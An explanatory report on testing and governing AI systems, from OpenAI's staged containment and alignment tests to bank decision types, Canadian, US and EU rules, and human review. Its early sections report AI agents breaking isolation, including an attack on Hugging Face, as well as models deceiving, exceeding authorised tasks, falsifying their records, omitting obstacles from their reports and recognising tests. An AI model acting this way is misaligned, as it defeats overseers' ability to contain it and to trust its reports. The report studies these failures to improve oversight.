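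Such precautions take time. In *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Maundrill (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had temporarily slowed its testing and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The table draws on a detailed summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

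| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Whether the isolation holds against teams of its strongest models, and how easy the model is to monitor |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Whether the model gets around restrictions, how it behaves in replays of real coding work, and how easy it is to monitor |
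| Public release | Whatever users and customers connect to it | A wider set of alignment and safety tests, and resistance to automated attacks; outside testers also examine the most capable models |

In the research stage, OpenAI tests the isolation first because it doesn't think anyone can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and it may take a huge number of actions that no person reviews. Research projects can also be larger than anything a customer would run. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single maths problem.

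The isolation failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. A test of monitoring should therefore measure how long it takes both to notice a problem and to stop the model.

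Internal use gives a model much more access, because it can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. A company that tested behaviour only before public release would let the model work on those systems untested. OpenAI therefore requires tests of alignment and ease of monitoring before a model leaves isolation.

A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down a plan to cheat before carrying it out. Testing how easily a model can be monitored deserves a high priority because other test results depend on it. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention its plans, finding no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence of good conduct.

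A model that passes these tests may still be unsafe to use internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff who used it found new kinds of failure that the earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. The company concluded that tests are most useful when they match the type and length of work in real use.

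OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and it also reviews alerts from internal use before public release. Internal use therefore serves as another round of testing, in which the model does real work with real access. This finds problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it can also cause real damage.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

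These results were enough to stop a release, even though a model can have either fault without crossing a capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. If OpenAI had ranked its tests only by dangerous abilities, it might have treated the results as minor.

However, the results came late. The decision became public on 28 September, after OpenAI had trained the model and planned its release. On the same day, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Alignment tests during training could reveal the same faults while they were easier to correct.

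A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An average of these results could reassure a company that wanted the model to manage its servers, even though the model had become worse at reporting the failures that would harm the company most.

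### Training that improves only the score

A developer that finds misbehaviour in a test can train the model on similar cases. Its test score will probably improve, but the model may have learned only to handle that kind of case.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) used fictional dilemmas to test how training affects misbehaviour in older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model on a different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

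A low rate of misbehaviour is stronger evidence of good behaviour when the developer has not trained the model on similar cases. A team could divide its tests into two groups, using one to guide training and the other to check the result. If misbehaviour fell from 10% to 1% in the first group but only to 9% in the second, most of the improvement would be specific to the cases used in training. The second group stops being a fair check once developers adjust the training to improve results on it, so the team has to keep writing new tests.

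OpenAI's experience with its long-running model was more encouraging. It found that better results on tests it had built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Those tests may have worked better because they resembled the model's real work. But OpenAI also added monitoring and gave users more control before it restored access, so the tests and training may not fully explain the safer behaviour.

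### Models that recognise tests

A propensity test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which is one reason it can't guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems.

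Recognition can improve a score when behaviour in real use has not changed at all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and in 1% of all other situations:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests the model recognises | 80% | 95% |
| Misbehaviour in the tests as a whole | 0.28% | 0.145% |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 1% | 1% |

The new version appears to misbehave about half as often as the old one, but it is just as likely to misbehave in real use. Testers could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test. This works only if recognition leaves some trace in what the model writes, and if the model recognised the test in 95% of runs, only 50 of every 1,000 would remain. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, those 50 runs would contain none about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

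Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were taking a test, and their efforts to pass it led to the attack. METR found that the agents expected the scorer to read their records, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Testers still have good reason to keep their own record of what a model does where the model can't alter it.

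For the server agent, a company could combine a test that the developer never used in training, replays of past maintenance jobs, and a check of what the agent did on a sample of real jobs. Suppose hidden failures per 1,000 jobs fell from ten to one in the developer's test but stayed at ten in the sample of real jobs. The company should then give more weight to the real jobs and keep the agent from erasing databases until it can explain the difference.

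## How testing depends on what the system decides or does

A fault that is minor in a chat assistant can cost a company a lot of money in an agent that runs its servers. The harm from a mistake about a person also depends on what the system is doing. If a bank's AI model misreads a customer's income while explaining a loan, the customer may be confused for a few minutes, but the same mistake in a mortgage decision may lose them the house they hoped to buy.

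Decision type means whether a system informs, recommends, decides or acts, and whether anyone can reverse the result. An organisation can work it out by asking:

- What does the system do? It may give a person information, recommend a decision, make the decision or carry it out.
- How much does the outcome matter to the person it affects?
- Can anyone reverse the outcome, and can the person appeal?
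- Does a human really review it? A reviewer needs enough time and information to spot a mistake, and the authority to overrule the system.

Appeals, opt-outs and human oversight affect both the severity and the likelihood of harm. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, a guide for US regulators by the SCSP and Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, treats difficulty of appeal as a factor in how long a harm lasts. It treats the lack of an opt-out, or too little human oversight to correct problems, as making harm more likely. But a right of appeal helps only the people who use it. If a bank wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 50 appeal successfully, the other 950 are no better off.

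### One model in four parts of a bank

Suppose a bank uses the same model for four jobs:

| Use | What the system does | Possible error | Tests this use adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a loan | Informs | It states the wrong fee for early repayment | Whether answers match the bank's terms, and whether customers understand them |
| Scoring an applicant | Recommends | It counts a shared debt twice | Whether scores predict repayment, whether errors are more common for some groups, and how closely staff follow the score |
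| Rejecting an applicant | Decides | It refuses somebody who would have repaid | How often refusals are wrong, whether the stated reason is the real one, and whether appeals correct mistakes |
| Moving money | Acts | It pays the wrong account | Wrong, repeated and hijacked payments, and whether staff can stop or recover them |

Wrong refusals are especially hard to count. When a borrower defaults, the bank learns that it made a bad loan, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose the bank lends to 200 of the 10,000 applicants the system refuses each year, and breaks even when 90% of such borrowers repay. If 160 of them (80%) repay, the refusals are justified on average, but if 190 (95%) do, the bank is turning away good customers. The bank pays for this test through defaults, and it would have to leave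 out people whom a loan could clearly harm, so the sample would not represent every refusal.

Testing a stated reason takes less work. If the system says it refused an application because of low income, testers can raise the income in a copy and see whether the decision changes.

The bank can also change the type of decision the system makes about payments. If the bank holds every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, staff can cancel a mistake before the money leaves. The testers then need to find out whether anyone looks at the payments during that time.

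### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sorts automated decision systems into four levels. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal institutions and not to private banks:

| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who can make the final decision | Who approves the system |
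|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | At least one | The system | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A human | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

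At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. The level therefore affects who checks the system more than what the department tests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

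Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Level II starts at 26% of the points, Level III at 51% and Level IV at 76%. The one question about the type of decision is worth at most 8 points, compared with 52 for the questions about impact and 55 for those about data. A serious decision is therefore not enough by itself to reach Level III. A system with the highest possible scores for decision and impact, and none for anything else, would get 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. A real system would also get points for other questions.

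Another 41 questions cover measures to reduce risk, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these questions can deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction would lower a system with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) to 76.5 (45%, Level II), and the department could let it decide alone. Good safeguards may justify less supervision, but an audit trail does not show how often a system is wrong.

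The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower level. It would be more cautious to use the highest-scoring option until the department knows the answer. But departments must publish their results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

### High-impact AI in the US government

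US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) also known as M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system with human oversight can still be high-impact. OMB presumes that many uses qualify, including decisions about federal loans, benefits and jobs.

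The memo requires seven practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use
- assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it for harm after launch
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
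- let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model still has to test it, for example by sending it sample cases and examining the answers. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

Small, short pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The duties also don't apply to a system on OMB's list if the agency decides that it is not a principal basis for any decision.

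The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact. The department made this judgement itself, and it removed the duty to test them. The change may have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. Several large departments had published no update.

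### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. One listed use is assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the purpose stays the same.

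The Act exempts a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves work that a human has finished, for example by making a letter clearer.
- It looks for departures from past patterns of decisions, and a human properly reviews what it finds.
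- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

The European Commission considers that a system does more than preparatory work if it recommends a result in a particular case. The Commission would also assess a system's parts together, so a provider can't qualify for the exemption by splitting the system into parts that each look harmless. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's finances or reliability, so a system that scores people for credit can't qualify.

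Other uses in a bank are not on the list. A chatbot that helps applicants complete a form is not high-risk, even if it tells them how an answer might affect their chances. Neither is a system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. OMB, by contrast, presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. There is a good argument for OMB's approach, because a false accusation of fraud can stop a loan as effectively as a low score.

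If a public lender used the bank's model, the three schemes would probably treat it as follows:

| Use | Canada | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a loan | Not covered if it plays no part in the decision | Not high-impact | Not high-risk |
| Scoring a person | Covered | High-impact if the score is a principal basis for the decision | High-risk |
| Rejecting a person | Covered | High-impact | High-risk |
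| Flagging fraud | Covered if it supports a decision | Presumed high-impact | Not high-risk if this is its main purpose |
| Paying out an approved loan | Not covered if it plays no part in the decision | High-impact if the payment significantly affects someone | Not on the list |

The last row shows a limit of schemes designed around decisions. An agent that pays approved loans into the wrong accounts could do more damage than a poor scoring system, yet it could fall outside two of the three schemes. The bank would have to find that risk by looking at what the agent can access and do.

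The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set a maximum error rate for a credit score, for example. Providers may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias if other data would not work, but they must protect the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

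None of these testing duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that began using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid the duties indefinitely.

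### When a recommendation becomes a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then people can usually obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company could try to avoid this rule by having a computer produce a score and a person make the decision.

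The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

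The ruling sets no threshold for how much reliance on a score is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to measure reliance. Loan officers who reject 97% of low-scoring applicants may be obeying the score or reaching the same conclusion from the same facts. A bank could distinguish the two by giving 200 old applications with low scores to two groups of officers and showing the score to only one group. If officers who see the score reject 97% and the others reject 60%, the score changes the outcome for 37 applicants in every 100, compared with 2 in every 100 if the others reject 95%.

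Regulators have tried to define what a human must do for the review to count. In Britain, where similar rules apply, LOTI and Shoosmiths advise in *Humans in the lead* (2026) that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This makes sense because an officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little chance of noticing that the data are wrong.

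### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Canada, the US and the EU all rely on human oversight to some extent, but people often follow a computer's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

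| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and the radiologists may have been less careful than usual because no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which gave them more reason for suspicion than a good system would.

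*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging evidence from real work at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the radiologists, they had information besides the case in front of them, including what the caller had said and the family's records. The fault was an accident, not a planned experiment, so the study can't show which of these helped.

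*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when the person was better than the AI. Adding a human reviewer is therefore most promising where the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't.

A bank can measure this by secretly adding cases with known answers to its reviewers' work. It needs to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because reviewers can also make things worse. Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors but also overrule 2% of the correct recommendations:

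Errors without review: 10,000 × 5% = 500

Errors the reviewers miss: 500 × 60% = 300

Correct recommendations they overrule: 9,500 × 2% = 190

Errors after review: 300 + 190 = 490

The reviewers catch 200 errors but introduce others, so the total falls by only ten. The review might still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are worse than the ones they introduce, for example if the reviewers prevent wrong refusals but approve some loans that later fail.

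### Utah's acne prescriptions

Some organisations reduce human review in stages as a system builds up a record. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how the oversight changes. The last column of this table is a calculation, and assumes that the doctor finds no errors:

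| Patients | Doctor's role | What the system does | Highest error rate that fits the results, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | Recommends | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Decides | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Decides | Depends on the size of the sample |

The 3% is the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A system that gets 1 in 100 prescriptions wrong would get through the first stage without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it then treated 50,000 people, it would make about 500 mistakes.

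One hundred cases are enough to reveal a system's frequent errors, but not its rare, dangerous ones. If one patient in 2,000 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. Early patients may also differ from later ones, and a harmful reaction might appear only after the doctor has approved the prescription.

The calculation also depends on the doctor noticing every error. If the doctor notices only half, 100 apparently correct prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Including some prescriptions that are known to be wrong could show how many errors the doctor notices, as with the bank's reviewers.

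The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the system gets worse. Suppose the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate rises to 5%, there is a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it rises to only 1%, the chance is 18%, and the doctor will take five or six weeks on average to see one. After a model update, the earlier cases could be a poor guide to the new version, so a careful organisation would check every case again for a while.

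Utah's main protection may be the kind of decision the system makes, rather than the number of cases. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most mistakes are likely to be mild and patients can stop the treatment. The same 100 cases would be much weaker grounds for letting a system prescribe powerful drugs or move large sums of money. A bank would need about 30,000 consecutive payments without an error to show that fewer than one in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. It could start sooner by limiting the agent to $100 per payment and raising the limit as its record of correct payments grows.

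## How organisations decide whether a use is appropriate at all

Whether an organisation should use an AI system at all is a separate question from whether the system passes its tests. For example, an email assistant that predicts which staff are about to resign could pass every test, and an employer could still use it to withhold training and promotion from the people it flags, including someone who had only complained to a friend about a bad week.

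An organisation that tests a system before deciding whether a use is appropriate will find it harder to reject that use, because by then it has spent money and perhaps promised the product to a customer. Deciding first also avoids testing uses that nobody should pursue. But sometimes a team needs a small trial before it can decide, because whether a use is appropriate depends partly on whether the system can do the task at all.

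### Three grounds for refusing a use

Some uses cannot work. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could predict from a picture of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a task that no system could do. Critics of the software pointed out that the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record is bias in whom society labels a criminal.

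Other uses harm people even when the system works as intended. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image without that person's consent. Making the app more accurate makes the harm worse, so no test result could count in its favour.

A use can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In 2011, Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them suddenly lost much of their support, the state told the American Civil Liberties Union that the formula was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it and revealed that the developers had discarded two thirds of their records because of errors. Raji and colleagues describe how even the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result.

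The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Idaho could have improved its system by publishing the formula, giving appeal officers the power to overrule it, and using better data. Similar changes would not make the face-reading software or the nudification app appropriate.

### Microsoft's review process

At Microsoft, a product team fills in an impact assessment early in a project. The template has questions about where, how and in which languages the team will deploy the system, and for which intended uses. The accompanying guide covers who has a stake in the system, whether the technology is ready and what role humans play. For the resignation predictor, the team should list the staff as stakeholders as well as the managers who want the predictions.

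The assessment also checks for three kinds of use, which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines:

- Restricted uses have specific limits, usually on development or deployment, which the company's Office of Responsible AI sets and updates.
- Sensitive uses could significantly affect people or society, so the team must notify the office and take extra steps.
- Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that the system was not designed or evaluated for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid.

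If a manager used a meeting summariser to rate employees, that could be an unsupported use. Labelling a use as unsupported warns customers but does not by itself stop them.

A sensitive use goes to a special review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a foreseeable use or misuse triggers this review if it could have any of three effects:

- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example through a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
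- Significant physical or psychological injury, for example through a safety alert system in a factory.
- A restriction of human rights, for example through cameras in public places that could limit freedom of assembly.

A Microsoft witness gave a Canadian parliamentary committee further examples, including systems that affect employment or education and systems that vulnerable people might use (transcript on openparliament.ca). The resignation predictor would trigger a review because it could affect promotions.

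Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the review of a face recognition case. An employee submitted three proposed uses through a central intake tool. A staff member designated as a "Responsible AI Champ" gathered the facts, assessed the likely effects and looked for guidance from similar past cases. Cases that have no precedent or need more expertise go to a working group on sensitive uses.

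The 2022 version of Microsoft's internal standard also told teams to check their systems against the definitions at least once a year. This is sensible because customers find new uses for a product after its release. The standard also requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Microsoft applies this requirement to systems that claim to infer people's emotions, and decides case by case whether the science supports them.

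The best-known refusal came early in the programme. Reuters reported in April 2019 that Microsoft had rejected a California law enforcement agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they stopped and compare it with a database of suspects. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had concluded that police would wrongly hold women and people from minorities for questioning more often, because the system was trained mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft did supply face recognition to an American prison, which it considered a more limited setting.

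Smith objected on grounds of accuracy, so better training data would weaken his objection. A separate objection is that police would be searching for criminals among people they had no particular reason to suspect, and this would remain even if the system never made a mistake. A company that records only the objection about accuracy may approve the same request a few years later.

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 submissions for sensitive-use review since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of these 450 concerned AI agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30%, or about 135, were custom systems for particular customers, and roughly 28 of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build some applications.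 But the figures are for submissions, so outsiders can't calculate how often the review leads to a refusal. The refusal rate matters because the reviewers work for the company that would earn money from the sale.

A review can also lead to limits on the product. The agent Copilot Cowork was reviewed because it can take actions such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Microsoft released it with a rule that users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original instructions already allowed it. Cowork also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance.

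### Usage policies at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer with millions of customers can't review every use individually, so it also writes general rules. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 and OpenAI's of October 2025 both allow many high-risk uses on condition that a human takes part:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing, academic testing and admissions, journalism | Many of the same areas, plus critical infrastructure, migration, law enforcement and national security |
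| Who must review | A professional qualified in the field, before the advice or decision is final | A human; tailored legal or medical advice needs a licensed professional |
| Other conditions | The business must tell people that it uses AI | Some uses are banned even with review, such as predicting crime from personal traits alone |
| Main limit | Applies when the output goes to consumers, not to other businesses | Applies to high-stakes decisions that a customer wants to automate |

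Anthropic requires more of the reviewer, while OpenAI covers more areas of government. Anthropic's exemption for dealings between businesses could leave out uses that affect individuals. For example, if a credit agency sold a model's scores to a bank, the scores might determine whether an applicant got a loan, even though the applicant would never see them.

Both policies are hard to enforce because the developer can see a request but usually can't see what the customer does with the answer. A loan officer could approve every recommendation in five seconds and still meet a requirement for human review. The experiment with radiologists showed that even experienced professionals often accept wrong advice from a computer, so requiring human review does little to make an inappropriate use appropriate.

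### The argument that many systems cannot do their task

Raji and colleagues think that companies and critics alike move too quickly to questions of ethics and assume that the product works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many AI systems in use do not work.
2. Some of these cannot be repaired, because the task itself is impossible.
3. A system that does not work has no benefit to weigh against the harm it causes.
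4. An organisation should therefore establish that a system works before it debates whether the system is fair, and should not release one that fails.

To support the first step, Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, for instance, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people, one of whom had to file for bankruptcy. The cases show that failures are varied and can be serious, but not how common they are, because the researchers started from a database of incidents and controversies, which would not include systems that work without incident.

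The second step covers two kinds of impossibility. A system cannot predict criminality from faces because nothing in the data has any real connection to criminality. In predictive policing, there may be a connection, but the system would need a complete record of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has. Police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. An ordinary test would miss this problem because if a tool sends officers to the streets they already patrol, they will find crime there, and the records will make the tool look accurate.

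Some uses that are impossible in practice now may become possible as AI systems improve. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent $62 million on IBM's Watson without getting results, partly because the software couldn't reliably extract the order of treatments from doctors' notes. Current language models read such notes far better. Other limits will remain however good the models become, since no model can recover crimes that nobody recorded. An organisation that refuses a use because the system can't do it should therefore write down what is missing, and reconsider if that changes.

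The paper's general scepticism has held up less well than its analysis of particular tasks. In 2022 it called fears of losing control of an AI agent "extremely premature", four years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But step three does not depend on how capable AI is in general, since even a model that can prove theorems can't tell from a face whether someone has a criminal record.

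Under this argument, whoever proposes a use has to justify it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns similar concerns into questions for a team to answer and document, about whether the prediction is a legitimate task and whether the data suit it. For the resignation predictor, a team could ask whether any difference between the old emails of people who left and those of people who stayed is related to leaving, or only reflects their different jobs.

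### The argument against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower argument about systems that may predict better than chance. It covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, when somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The resignation predictor qualifies if managers act on its predictions. The definition excludes models that predict traffic and fixed rules such as a minimum income for a loan.

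1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. Seven recurring flaws undermine those claims.
3. The flaws come from the method itself, so redesigning a particular system will not easily remove them.
4. A system that fails to meet its own stated goals lacks a minimum condition for being legitimate.
5. People should therefore presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

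The examples in this table come mostly from Wang and colleagues:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A university correctly predicts that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help because she is moving to another city |
| The system predicts a substitute for what matters | A health programme selected patients by expected cost instead of need, although people with poor access to care may cost less |
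| The people judged differ from those in the data | In some places that use a US pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict | Epic claimed its sepsis tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time, but an outside study found 63% |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Reliable borrowers in one group are refused loans more often than those in another |
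| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and they had no recourse |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect the kidneys they had |

The unequal errors arise because the groups default at different rates. Suppose a lender's system catches 60% of future defaulters in each of two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and 60% of its warnings are correct in each group. If 100 people in the first group would default, the system flags 100 and is wrong about 40 of them, or 4.4% of the 900 who would repay. If 300 in the second group would default, it flags 300 and is wrong about 120, or 17.1% of the 700 who would repay. A reliable borrower in the second group is almost four times as likely to receive a false warning, even though a warning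 is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The lender can equalise the false-warning rates only by letting the groups differ in the share of defaulters caught or the share of warnings that are correct.

For the third step, Wang and colleagues examined eight systems in use, in areas including bail, hiring, credit and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in every system. However, they chose the systems for their importance, not at random, and some of the evidence comes from similar systems or from their own analysis. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much harm it does. A slight mismatch between grades and ability, for example, does much less harm than falsely accusing 30,000 parents.

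Wang and colleagues conclude with a presumption against predictive uses rather than a ban, and they apply it more strictly as the stakes rise. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday, but a court needs a great deal for predicting who will reoffend, because the defendant can't choose another court and may lose their freedom.

### When the human process is worse

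The strongest reply to both arguments is that somebody still has to choose which defendants to release if the system is refused, and human judges are inconsistent. A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

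Those gains have not appeared in court. In the first randomised trial of such a tool with a real judge's decisions, covering 1,891 cases, the tool's recommendations matched the judge's decision about 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant effect on either kind of error. These results don't contradict the simulation, which used a different tool and a simulated judge who follows every recommendation. But the results an organisation gets from installing a tool depend on how people use it, which the simulation doesn't measure.

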